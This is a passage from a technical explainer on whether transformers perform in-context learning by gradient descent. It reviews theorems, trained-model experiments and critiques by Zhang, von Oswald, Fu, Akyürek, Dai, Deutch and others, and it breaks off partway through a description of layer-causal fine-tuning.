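The proofs above describe the best layer but not whether training reaches it. The loss is not convex, so gradient descent could get stuck. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that it doesn't, under conditions. Their inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Lambda$, the rules are standard Gaussian, and the answers are exact. Training uses unlimited prompts and vanishingly small steps. After training on prompts with $N$ demonstrations, the layer's prediction for a prompt with $M$ demonstrations is

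$$\hat y = x^\top \Gamma^{-1} \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I ,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances of the $d$ input entries. This is one preconditioned step from zero. For evenly spread inputs of variance 1, $\Gamma^{-1}$ is just the learning rate $1/(1 + (d+1)/N)$, and the layer is von Oswald and colleagues' construction with that rate. Ten-entry inputs and ten demonstrations give 0.48. The rate is below 1 because the inputs in a short prompt are unevenly spread by chance, and a full step would amplify the unevenness.

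In the theorem, training starts from weights where the value matrix reads only the answer and the key and query matrices compare only the inputs, as in the construction. Zhang and colleagues show that the entries that start at zero stay at zero throughout training. So the theorem proves that training finds the right learning rate and preconditioner, but it assumes which matrices read the inputs and which reads the answer. Von Oswald and colleagues' experiments give some evidence without this assumption, since they started from small random weights. With one head, some of their runs made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped, and using two heads removed this delay.

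Zhang and colleagues also assume an unlimited supply of training tasks. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, layers trained repeatedly on the same 128 tasks did not match the gradient step, but layers trained on more than 2,048 tasks matched it almost perfectly. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) exactly solved training on a finite set of tasks for a simplified layer with a fixed value matrix. This layer's prediction is linear in its trainable weights, so training it is a linear regression with one data point per task and $d(d+1)$ weights that affect the prediction.

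In their solution, the weights approach their final values exponentially, at a different rate in each direction. With fewer tasks than weights and no weight decay, some directions have a rate of zero, so training never changes the weights along them. Ten-entry inputs give 110 weights, so 128 tasks are barely enough to determine them all. This may be why training failed on the smallest training set in von Oswald and colleagues' experiment, although they also trained the layer's value matrix.

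### Are the matrices too sparse to be realistic?

Shen and colleagues doubt that a real language model could contain this construction, because nearly all of the construction's weights are zero. If the input and the answer each take up 4,096 entries, the size of a token vector in LLaMA-7B, the key and query matrices each have 8,192 rows and columns but only 4,096 nonzero entries, so more than 99.99% of their entries are zero. About 75% of the value matrix is zero even if $W_0$ contains no zeros. In LLaMA and GPT-J, they counted the weights below a small threshold and found a far smaller share than the construction requires.

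But many of the zeros in the key and query matrices depend on how we choose to write those matrices. The layer uses only their product $W_K^\top W_Q$, so we can multiply $W_K$ by any invertible matrix and adjust $W_Q$ to keep the product the same. This can fill in every column that reads the input, which lowers the share of zeros from 99.99% to 50%. Only the columns for the answer must stay zero.

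The remaining zeros depend on the choice of basis, meaning which entries of a token hold which information. The construction stores the input in some entries and the answer in others, but a language model could spread both over all entries. In the regression example, we can rotate every token with

$$U = \frac13 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first demonstration, (1,0,2), becomes (2,0,1), and the test token, (1,2,0), becomes (0,2,1). The key and query matrices that do the same job on the rotated tokens are both

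$$\frac19 \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & -4 \\ 2 & 8 & 2 \\ -4 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has no zeros. The dot product of the first demonstration's key with the query vector is still 1, and with the value matrix rotated to match, the prediction is still 2.2.

Rank doesn't depend on the basis. Both versions of $W_K^\top W_Q$ have rank 2, the number of input entries, and both versions of $P W_V$ have rank 1, the size of the answer. In any basis, the keys also don't depend on the part of a token that determines the values. These properties would be a better test of a real model than the number of zeros. Key size limits the rank, so a head with 64-entry keys, as in the original transformer, can take the full step only for inputs with at most 64 independent directions.

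The replies remove the objection about zeros, but they are not evidence that LLaMA takes gradient steps. Testing that would first require finding the directions in which its tokens store inputs and answers. A later section covers the evidence from language models.

Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J through training. Its accuracy on news classification with demonstrations hardly changed over the period they examined, while its weights kept changing. They argue that an explanation requiring one specific set of weights can't account for this. The argument is weaker because the matrices can change without changing their products, so many sets of weights produce the same step. But they averaged the changes over all layers, so their measurement doesn't show whether any relevant products stayed fixed.

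### Prompts of a different length

Shen and colleagues' objection to the projection matrix is harder to answer. The construction sets $P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$, which depends on the number of demonstrations $N$, but a model's weights can't change from prompt to prompt. They point out that $P$ becomes infinite when there are no demonstrations. That case is harmless, because a trained layer has one fixed $P$, and without demonstrations it multiplies a sum of zero. On longer prompts, however, a fixed $P$ makes the update overshoot, which is also why linear attention did worse than softmax in He and colleagues' comparison.

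For ten-entry standard Gaussian inputs and noiseless answers, a layer trained on ten demonstrations has a best learning rate of 1/21 for the summed loss. With 40 demonstrations and the same learning rate, its predictions are on average 1.9 times too large. Adding 30 correct demonstrations raises its squared error from 0.52 to 1.8 times that of always guessing zero.

Von Oswald and colleagues didn't face this problem in their main experiment because every prompt had ten demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues avoid it with an architecture that divides by the prompt length. With this division, 40 demonstrations lower the error in the same example from 0.52 to 0.34. But the learning rate is still the one for the training length, so with unlimited demonstrations, the prediction of the layer trained on ten would be only 48% of the correct value.

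### Prompts with different inputs

A trained layer can tolerate some differences between training and test prompts. Zhang and colleagues show that the rule in the test prompt can be any weight vector, and that the test input can come from a different distribution than the demonstrations' inputs. If the answers are noisy or nonlinear, the layer approaches the best linear predictor as the training and test prompts get longer. These results require the demonstrations' inputs to have the same covariance as in training.

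If that covariance changes, the stored preconditioner is wrong. Multiplying all inputs by $c$ multiplies the layer's predictions by about $c^2$, as in the doubled regression example, but leaves least-squares predictions unchanged. Training on varied inputs doesn't solve the problem for a single layer. Zhang and colleagues gave every training prompt its own variances, drawing one for each input entry from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the trained layer multiplies the correct contribution of an entry with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/3$. This factor averages 1/3 and is correct only when $\lambda = 3$. Training settles on a small step because entries with large variances dominate the loss.

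They ran the same kind of test on full transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and 20-entry inputs. A model trained on inputs with a fixed covariance still worked on inputs with varied covariances if the variances weren't too large, but it failed when the test variances were four or nine times larger. Training on varied inputs helped, although the model was still less accurate than least squares at the largest scale. These transformers therefore do something that one fixed gradient step can't.

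Correlated demonstrations cause a different mismatch. Letey and colleagues showed that they are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, so the best learning rate is smaller. If ten correlated demonstrations are equivalent to a third as many independent ones, the best rate in the ten-entry example falls from 0.48 to 0.23. A layer trained on independent demonstrations would still use 0.48 and do slightly worse than guessing zero, while one trained on correlated demonstrations would have 77% of the error of guessing zero.

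Letey and colleagues suggest that linear attention gains little from a test input that resembles the demonstrations because it reduces the correlations to a few sums over the whole prompt, while softmax can give more weight to the most informative tokens. Their formulas assume that the range of the correlations doesn't grow with the prompt. The theory can break down when correlations have a longer range, as one might expect in text.

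### Closer to a real transformer

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on prompts with the input and the answer in separate, alternating tokens, as in real prompts. Despite its two layers, it reached the error of only one gradient step, and it took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before its error dropped, the first layer's output became highly sensitive to the neighbouring token. They infer that the first layer copies each answer into the token with its input, and that the second layer takes the gradient step. The first layer learned this copying with softmax attention but not with linear attention.

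Softmax hurt performance on regression itself. One softmax head could not match a gradient step, and two heads with nearly opposite weights came closer but still did not match it. Adding layer normalization before a linear-attention layer also raised its error and made it less similar to gradient descent, although the normalized layer did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training.

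To go beyond linear rules, they put a feed-forward network in front of one linear-attention layer and trained both to predict points on sine waves from ten examples. The attention layer can then take a gradient step on the features that the network computes. They also trained a second model in which they fixed the attention weights to the construction and trained only the feed-forward network and the token embeddings. The two models had similar errors and made similar predictions, both before and after the attention layer. The features stay fixed after training, and the prompt changes only the linear model on top of them.

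## Do stacked layers take several gradient steps?

One layer of linear attention can take at most one gradient step, which leaves about half of the squared error on von Oswald and colleagues' regression prompts. If each additional layer took another step, a deep transformer could get close to the exact solution. Small stacks of linear-attention layers learn to work in steps, but their steps are better than those of plain gradient descent. In larger regression-trained transformers, the error falls faster with depth than it would under plain gradient descent.

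### How a second layer could take a second step

The first layer's step can affect the second layer only through the tokens, so the first layer has to write the new residuals into the demonstration tokens.

The hand-built layer from the previous section already does this. In the regression example, it leaves 1 and 1.4 in the answer slots of the two demonstrations and −2.2 in the slot of the test token. A second layer with the same matrices then works from these tokens:

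| Key | Answer slot after layer 1 | Value | Dot product with (1,2) | Change to the test slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| (1,1) | 1.4 | −0.28 | 3 | −0.84 |
| Sum | | | | −1.04 |

The test slot falls to −3.24, so the prediction rises from 2.2 to 3.24, the same as after two steps of gradient descent. The second layer also lowers the residuals to 0.52 and 0.64, which a third layer could use for another step.

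Each layer takes one gradient step from zero weights on a new regression problem whose targets are the previous layer's residuals, and the test token adds up the predictions. Plain attention matches a squared-error step only when the weights start at zero, so it works at every layer here without access to the current weights.

Stacked layers take several gradient steps only if each layer passes updated residuals to the next. If the first layer updated only the test token, the second would use the answers 2 and 3 again and add another 2.2, bringing the prediction to 4.4. The demonstrations also have to attend to each other in both directions, which a causal mask prevents.

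### Trained stacks improve on plain gradient descent

When von Oswald and colleagues trained stacks of linear-attention layers, the models generally had lower error than the same number of plain gradient steps with a tuned learning rate. The simplest case was a looped model, which applies one layer twice with the same weights. It also changed the inputs stored in the tokens:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma \sum_i x_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j),$$

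where $\gamma$ is a single learned number. They call gradient descent with this additional change GD++. An attention layer can make it in the same pass as the gradient step, if its value matrix keeps the inputs instead of deleting them.

Changing the inputs helps because gradient descent is slow when the inputs spread widely in some directions and narrowly in others. The wide directions limit the learning rate, since a large step would overshoot there, so the narrow directions need many steps. The condition number of $S = \sum_i x_i \otimes x_i$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, measures how uneven the spread is. In the regression example, it is 6.9. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the first layer changes the demonstration inputs to (0.6, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), and the condition number falls to 1.8. The layer changes the test input in the same way, so the residuals still follow a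 linear rule. At the best learning rate for each case, the next step shrinks the residuals to 29% of their size with the changed inputs and to 75% with the original ones.

In the looped models that von Oswald and colleagues trained, the learned values of $\gamma$ fit this explanation. For prompts with 10, 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations, $\gamma$ was 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029. With 25 demonstrations, the eigenvalues of $S$ ranged from 0.097 to 7.7 over 10,000 tasks. Putting $\gamma = 0.099$ into their formula reduces the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from about 80 to about 16. But $\gamma$ almost halves each time the prompt doubles, from 25 to 50 demonstrations and from 50 to 100, so the correction is tuned to the prompt length, just like the learning rate of a single layer.

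The looped two-layer model and GD++ made similar predictions, reached the same error, and did about equally badly on inputs larger than those in training. A model with weights halfway between the two also worked. A five-layer model with separate weights in each layer reached an error close to zero and also matched GD++, once von Oswald and colleagues tuned a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for each step, ten numbers in all. They couldn't find a correction that made weights halfway between this model and GD++ work, so the evidence for the five-layer model comes only from its predictions, and the match got worse on inputs far outside the training range.

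Separate weights for each layer helped more than additional depth. A looped model with ten layers did worse than the five-layer model with separate weights. A twelve-layer model with feed-forward networks and four heads per layer, but no layer normalization, also behaved much like GD++.

### What the proofs say about several layers

For a single layer, under the conditions described earlier, the weights with the lowest possible loss (the global minimum) implement one preconditioned gradient step. The result for $L$ layers is much weaker. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues first restrict the weights so that each layer can change only the answer slots and can compare tokens only by their inputs, through a free matrix $A_\ell$. Any such model takes exactly $L$ gradient steps starting from zero, with $A_\ell$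 preconditioning step $\ell$. This is true for every choice of the matrices, so it is a property of the restricted architecture and not a result about training.

Their theorem about the training loss assumes that the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the rules have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. It considers the models in which every $A_\ell$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and shows that this set contains points where the gradient of the loss is as close to zero as one likes. A point with zero gradient is a critical point. The claim that training leads to $L$ gradient steps would need more than this, for four reasons:

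- A critical point can be a bad model. If all attention weights are zero, the model ignores the prompt, but this is also a critical point of the unrestricted loss. Each layer's output contains a product of two weight matrices, so a small change to one has no effect while the other is zero.
- The theorem considers only changes to the matrices $A_\ell$. Ahn and colleagues also analyse models that may change the inputs. The critical points there perform GD++ when the inputs spread evenly, and in their experiments training did use this freedom. A good solution under the restriction may therefore not be a good one without it.
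- The loss can have several critical points, as they prove, and they don't characterise the others.
- The gradient may come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, like the slope of $e^{-x}$ as $x$ grows.

They prove a global result for two layers, but it also assumes the restricted form, with symmetric matrices and evenly spread inputs. Every candidate in that form already takes two gradient steps, so the theorem identifies the best steps but can't show that gradient steps beat another algorithm.

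Their experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. They trained a three-layer linear model, under the restriction, on prompts with 20 demonstrations and five-dimensional inputs whose variance differed by direction. The error fell almost to zero, and every $A_\ell$ came out close to a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$, with multiples of about 0.69, 0.43 and 1.71. Steps of different sizes make sense, because a step of size $a$ removes all the error along a direction in which the prompt's inputs have variance $1/a$ (after correcting for $\Sigma$). The three steps therefore remove all the error at variances of about 1.4, 2.3 and 0.6. A prompt with only 20 demonstrations will typically have variances above 1 in some directions and below 1 in others, even if the average is 1.

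Forcing all layers to share their weights makes the theory easier. For looped linear transformers, *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) proves that the global minimum takes several preconditioned gradient steps and that training with vanishingly small steps converges. This is the kind of result that is missing for ordinary stacks. But *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the guarantee is worse than what one step achieves. For $d$ input entries, $n$ demonstrations and $L$ loops, the convergence theorem can't guarantee a loss below about

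$$\frac{d^{5/2}\, L\, 4^L}{\sqrt n},$$

while a one-layer model reaches about $d^2/n$. Ignoring constants, ten-entry inputs and two loops would need 100 million demonstrations to guarantee a loss of about 1. One gradient step would by then have a loss of about one millionth.

The same paper proves a better bound, under which a looped model beats a single layer with two or more loops and reaches a very small loss if the number of loops grows logarithmically with $d$. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) also shows that looped linear transformers can take many gradient steps with a reasonable number of demonstrations if the condition number is low.

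The best looped model can depart from ordinary gradient descent. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), works out the optimal weights for two loops and two-entry inputs. The optimal matrix rescales the gradient and, with 15 or more demonstrations, also rotates it. Suppose the inputs in a prompt have variance 1.1 in one direction and 0.9 in the other. Two plain steps of size 1 leave 1% of the error in the weights. If each step also rotates the gradient by about 6 degrees, the two steps remove the error entirely, whichever direction has the larger variance. The symmetric matrices in Ahn and colleagues' two-layer theorem cannot produce such a rotation.

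### Do larger models use a second-order method?

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper models don't use gradient descent at all. Gradient descent is a first-order method, since it uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use the curvature, which for squared error is the matrix $S$. The weights that fit the demonstrations are $S^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the iterative version of Newton's method gets there by improving an estimate $M$ of the inverse:

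$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k \sum_i y_i x_i .$$

In the regression example, if the first estimate is $M_0 = 0.2\,I$, the first weights are (1, 0.6), the same as after one gradient step. Each iteration then squares the matrix that describes the remaining error, so the result matches twice as many gradient steps as before.

| Newton iterations | Equivalent gradient steps | Prediction (right answer 4) |
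|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.95 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.07 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.02 |
| 6 | 64 | 4.00 |

Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $S$ instead of the identity, but the squaring is the same. The first Newton iteration and the second gradient step both give 3.24, so we need a model with more than two layers to tell which method a transformer uses.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, including softmax and the causal mask, on noiseless prompts with up to 40 demonstrations and 20-entry inputs. To get a prediction from each layer, they froze the model and trained a new linear readout on that layer's vectors. The error fell from layer to layer. They then matched each layer to the number of Newton iterations, and separately to the number of gradient steps, whose errors were most similar to the layer's.

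Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the layers grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last layers added little because the predictions had already reached the least-squares solution. LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture, showed no such improvement across layers when trained the same way. Their predictions fitted recent demonstrations better than earlier ones, as in online gradient descent.

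A harder test used inputs with a condition number of 100, for which gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer's accuracy matched that of about 21 Newton iterations, as it had for evenly spread inputs. The directions in which the inputs varied most and least were different in every prompt, so no preconditioner stored in the weights could have compensated for them. The result rules out both plain gradient steps and preconditioned steps of the kind in Ahn and colleagues' theorem.

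Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, since BFGS, another such method, matched the model in the same way. They also prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, but the trained model can't be using this construction, because 21 iterations would need 29 layers and the model has 12. The proof also uses attention without a causal mask and with ReLU in place of softmax. The evidence from the trained model therefore shows how fast the error falls, but not how the layers compute. A new readout may also extract a better prediction from a layer than the later layers use.

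Fu and colleagues disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than it seems. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small models with linear attention, while Fu and colleagues trained a full transformer. GD++ also goes beyond first-order descent. After $k$ plain gradient steps, the weights depend on powers of $S$ up to about $k$. But GD++ replaces $S$ by $S(I-\gamma S)^2$ at every layer, which triples the highest power each time. Newton's method roughly doubles it at each step. Fu and colleagues themselves mention a 2024 result by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method. Much of the dispute is over whether such a variant still counts as gradient descent. The literal claim that each layer takes one plain gradient step on a fixed loss fails for both kinds of model.

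### The matching algorithm changes with size

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained ordinary softmax transformers of different sizes on regression prompts with eight-dimensional inputs and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. No single algorithm fit the transformers of every size.

| Layers | Closest method on noiseless prompts |
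|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, but a poor fit |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

The poor fit at one layer is consistent with the near-perfect match in the previous section, because the layer there had no softmax and each token already contained both an input and its answer.

The matches at greater depth show what answer a model gives, but not how it computes it. Gradient descent and Newton's method both converge to the least-squares solution if they run long enough, so any sufficiently accurate model will match it. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the answers, the large models instead matched ridge regression with the penalty theoretically best for that amount of noise. A model trained to minimise its error should do this, whatever its mechanism.

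In models for a task with four-entry inputs, trained probes could recover the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. One gradient step from zero produces a multiple of that sum, so this order is consistent with gradient descent, but equally consistent with Newton's method and the exact formula. The probes were much less accurate on a control model that had learned one fixed rule and so did not need to infer anything from the prompt. Nonlinear probes recovered both quantities more easily than linear ones, whereas the hand-built constructions store them in a form that a linear probe could recover.

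### What changes in a pretrained language model

Layers are harder to match to gradient steps in ordinary language models. Some layers must first combine each review with its label, and the causal mask prevents demonstrations from attending to later ones, so the residuals for earlier demonstrations are based on less data.

Layer normalization could also destroy the residuals. After the first layer in the regression example, the second demonstration's token changes from (1,1,3) to (1,1,1.4), so less than half of the error remains. Normalizing to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 turns both tokens into (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), so the next layer receives no information about the change. A real model's longer vectors would weaken this effect, but the model would still have to store the residuals in a way that survives normalization. When von Oswald and colleagues put a normalization step between two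 linear-attention layers, the trained model still resembled gradient descent but had a higher error than two gradient steps.

Feed-forward networks are a smaller problem. The twelve-layer model with these networks still resembled GD++, and they can also make a stack more powerful. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear attention with ReLU layers can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression. Logistic regression is closer to choosing a label than ordinary regression is. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist.

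Fu and colleagues cite two studies of real language models in which predictions on language tasks also improved from layer to layer. Improvement alone is weak evidence of gradient descent on the demonstrations, because a model that gradually works out the label of the most similar review would improve too. Ahn and colleagues also cite a 2018 finding that the hidden vectors of deep networks approximately follow gradient descent across layers, but that finding was about deep networks in general, not learning from a prompt.

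A more direct test would intervene on the layers. Suppose a two-layer model solves the regression example with plain gradient steps. Then we can calculate what each intervention should do:

| Intervention | Prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 3.24 |
| Stop layer 1 from changing the demonstration tokens | 4.4 |
| Skip one layer | 2.2 |
| Apply the second layer twice | 3.73 |
| Swap the layers | 3.24 |

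Swapping layers doesn't change the final weights, even if the layers have different learning rates, because plain gradient steps on the same squared-error loss give the same result in any order. Under GD++, the order matters because each layer changes the inputs for the next.

In a language model, the experiment would first use probes, like those of Akyürek and colleagues, to find the tokens that contain both a demonstration's input and its label. It would then freeze these tokens after the layer that combines the two, so that later layers update only the test input. If the layers pass on residuals, the model should then overshoot and give the demonstrated labels too much weight. Softmax wouldn't prevent this, because it averages only within a layer, and the residual connection still adds the layers' outputs. If the model instead looks up the labels of similar demonstrations, freezing should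 change little, because the frozen tokens already contain the labels.

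## Do pretrained language models act as if fine-tuned on their demonstrations?

The claim that GPT models learn in context by gradient descent has two readings. The stronger reading is that a language model with demonstrations in its prompt behaves as if it had been fine-tuned on them, so its own weights implicitly change. Deutch and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, call this the "strong" correspondence, and Dai and colleagues defended it. The weaker reading is that the language model trains a much smaller model, such as a linear rule, which exists only in its activations (the vectors it computes while reading the prompt).

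In the film review example, if the strong reading is right, "Beautiful film." and its label change the model's answers in the same way as a training step on that line, including side effects on unrelated text. If the weaker reading is right, the lower layers turn each review into a vector of features, and the upper layers fit a small classifier to these vectors and the two labels.

The weaker claim requires much less of the model. The gradient for a linear rule is the residual times the input, which one hand-built attention layer can compute. But the gradient for a weight in the fifth layer of a language model depends on every layer above it.

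Shen and colleagues distinguish claims about language models from claims about what transformers can do. Their Hypothesis 1 is that, for any weights produced by ordinary pretraining and any well-defined task, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent on all or part of the model. Hypothesis 2 is only that such weights exist for a given task. Regression-trained transformers and hand-built weights are evidence for Hypothesis 2 rather than Hypothesis 1, because researchers either chose the weights or trained them on the same kind of prompt they later tested, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. Shen and colleagues concede that Hypothesis 1 may be too strong, since one failure on one task refutes it, but nobody has worked out which restrictions would make it reasonable.

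### Dai and colleagues' comparison

Dai and colleagues tested the strong claim on two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They used six classification datasets: SST2, SST5 and MR (the sentiment of film reviews), Subj (subjective or objective sentences), AGNews (news topics) and CB (whether one sentence follows from another). Each prompt had up to 32 demonstrations. They fine-tuned the models with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent over the same demonstrations, updating only the key and value matrices.

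They tuned both procedures on the same validation examples they report results for. For prompting, they tried seven random draws of demonstrations per task and kept the best. For fine-tuning, they tried 36 learning rates. On SST5, none of the 36 raised the smaller model above its zero-shot accuracy, so they searched more finely and chose 0.00016. The rate for AGNews was 0.2, more than a thousand times larger. The table gives accuracy in percent.

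| | SST2, 1.3B model | Mean of six tasks, 1.3B | Mean of six tasks, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70.5 | 55.4 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 73.9 | 64.2 | 67.5 |
| In context | 92.7 | 75.5 | 76.5 |

Fine-tuning on the demonstrations raised accuracy on SST2 by 3.4 points, while putting the same demonstrations in the prompt raised it by 22.2 points. The prompted model was therefore right where the fine-tuned model was wrong on at least 18.8% of the reviews. Dai and colleagues interpret these results as showing that both procedures help. The results also show that the procedures differ, at least at these settings, so the remaining question is how much they have in common.

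Dai and colleagues used four measures of similarity, averaged here over the six datasets.

| What they compared | 1.3B | 2.7B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions: of the test inputs that fine-tuning corrects, the share that prompting also corrects | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Attention outputs: cosine similarity between the change that prompting makes and the change that fine-tuning makes | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
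| Attention to the test input: cosine similarity between the prompted and the fine-tuned model's scores | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 for the model before fine-tuning |
| Attention to the demonstrations: rank correlation between the two procedures | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

A prompted model that is right most of the time will also be right on most of the inputs that fine-tuning corrects, so a high score on the first measure is weaker evidence than it seems. On SST2, the prompted 1.3B model was right on 92.7% of all reviews and on 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. Across the six tasks, the first measure is about 10 points above the prompted model's ordinary accuracy for the smaller model and 13 points above it for the larger one. Most of this gap comes from SST5 and CB, and CB has only 56 validation examples. The measure also ignores the many inputs that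 only prompting gets right.

A cosine similarity of 0.186 is an angle of about 79 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. The similarity is clearly above the random control, but that control is weak because prompting and fine-tuning both make the right label more likely. Two changes with the same effect on the answer tend to share some direction, whatever produced them.

The control for attention to the test input is better, because it measures how similar the scores were to the prompted model's before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised this similarity by 0.10 and 0.08 in the two models. Much of the increase comes from one dataset, AGNews, where the similarity rose from 0.152 to 0.496 in the smaller model. Without AGNews, the increases are about 0.06 and 0.03.

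The last measure needs a stand-in for the fine-tuned model's attention to its training data, because the demonstrations are no longer in the prompt. Dai and colleagues followed the dual form and took the dot product of each training token's query vector with the query vector of the last token in the test prompt. A rank correlation of 0.2 means the two procedures put about 60% of the pairs of training tokens in the same order, where chance would give 50%. I would expect some agreement under almost any mechanism, because the "Label:" at the end of the test prompt resembles the "Label:" in every demonstration.

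### Attention with momentum

Dai and colleagues offered one more piece of support, from model design. If attention values are gradients, a trick that improves gradient descent might improve attention. They chose momentum and added a decaying sum of earlier values to the output of softmax attention at position $t$:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(V, K, q_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \beta^{\,t-i}\, v_i, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1 .$$

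They trained two language models with 350 million weights from scratch, one with the additional sum and one without. With the sum, perplexity on inputs of 1,024 tokens fell from 15.14 to 15.02, and mean accuracy on six tasks with demonstrations rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They took this as further support for their account of in-context learning.

In the dual form, momentum makes older training pairs count more than the newest ones, whereas the added sum favours the newest values. The sum also leaves out the keys, so it adds the same vector whatever the query is. Dai and colleagues say that the sum strengthens a bias towards recent tokens, and they cite earlier work in which such a bias helped language models. The experiment, with one training run for each version, therefore supports adding a recency term to small models, but it does not show that the analogy behind the design is correct.

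### What untrained models score

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1.3B model and found problems with the measures and the controls. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting one from another, which can distort the similarity between changes. For example, suppose the zero-shot output is $z = (1,0,0)$, the demonstrations add $(0, 1.73, 0)$, and fine-tuning adds $(0, 0, 1.73)$. These changes are orthogonal, so their similarity should be 0, but rescaling the outputs first makes it about 0.25.

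Both new outputs have length 2, so rescaling them to length 1 gives $(0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$. Subtracting $z$ leaves $(-0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0, 0.87)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.25. Rescaling shrinks the component along $z$ in both outputs, so both seem to have moved in a shared direction, away from $z$.

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so pure noise of this size scores 1/4, more than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. By the same calculation, noise as long as $z$ scores 0.15, and the score approaches 0.5 as the noise grows. A random change without the rescaling lacks the shared component, which would explain why the random control of Dai and colleagues stayed near zero. When Deutch and colleagues skipped the rescaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

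The measure of attention to the test input has a related defect. It compares the scores themselves, and both sets of scores still contain most of the zero-shot pattern, so a procedure that changes the scores a lot in the right direction can do worse than one that hardly changes them. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead.

Their most damaging control was an untrained transformer. Such a model can't learn in context, since that ability comes from pretraining, so any resemblance between its response to a prompt and its response to a training step can't come from a learned algorithm. They tested one model with random weights throughout, and another that kept the trained embeddings and layer normalization but randomized the rest. The table gives the corrected similarities, averaged over the five datasets for which they report these controls (all but AGNews). Its last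 row is a variant of fine-tuning that the next subsection explains.

| Model and type of fine-tuning | Change in attention outputs | Change in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, ordinary | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalization trained, ordinary | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained, ordinary | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Trained, layer by layer | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Pretraining made no difference on attention outputs. The trained model did better than the untrained one on attention scores, but about three quarters of its advantage comes from SST5, where it scored 0.31 and the untrained model scored 0.05. On the other four datasets, the trained model averaged 0.20 and the untrained model 0.18. The untrained model, whose weights are random, probably scores above zero because a prompt and a training step both add vectors that the model computes from the same tokens.

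Deutch and colleagues call this strong evidence against the strong correspondence. I would put it slightly differently, because the untrained control only removes the support that Dai and colleagues had found, while the low corrected scores count against the claim itself. As Deutch and colleagues point out, though, the measures assume that every attention layer applies gradient descent to the model, so a looser relation could hold without showing up in the scores.

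### Layers can't wait for the error

The structure of the model also gives reason to doubt that a prompt acts like fine-tuning. When a model reads demonstrations, the output of its fifth layer depends only on what the first five layers computed, a constraint that Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. During fine-tuning, however, the update to the fifth layer depends on the gradient of the final loss, which is backpropagated through all the layers above. An attention layer that imitated this update would need an error signal from later layers, which have not run yet.

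A model could avoid this problem by using its upper layers to simulate training a smaller model. Deutch and colleagues mention a 2023 construction in which a transformer's forward pass computes the backward pass of a smaller transformer, but they know of no evidence that real models do this. The weaker claim mostly avoids the problem because computing the gradient of a linear rule requires nothing from later layers.

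They then designed a version of fine-tuning that respects the constraint, layer-causal gradient descent. It processes the demonstrations one token at a time:

1. At every layer, it takes the attention output and applies the model's final normalization and output matrix, as if the model ended there. This gives a prediction of the next token.
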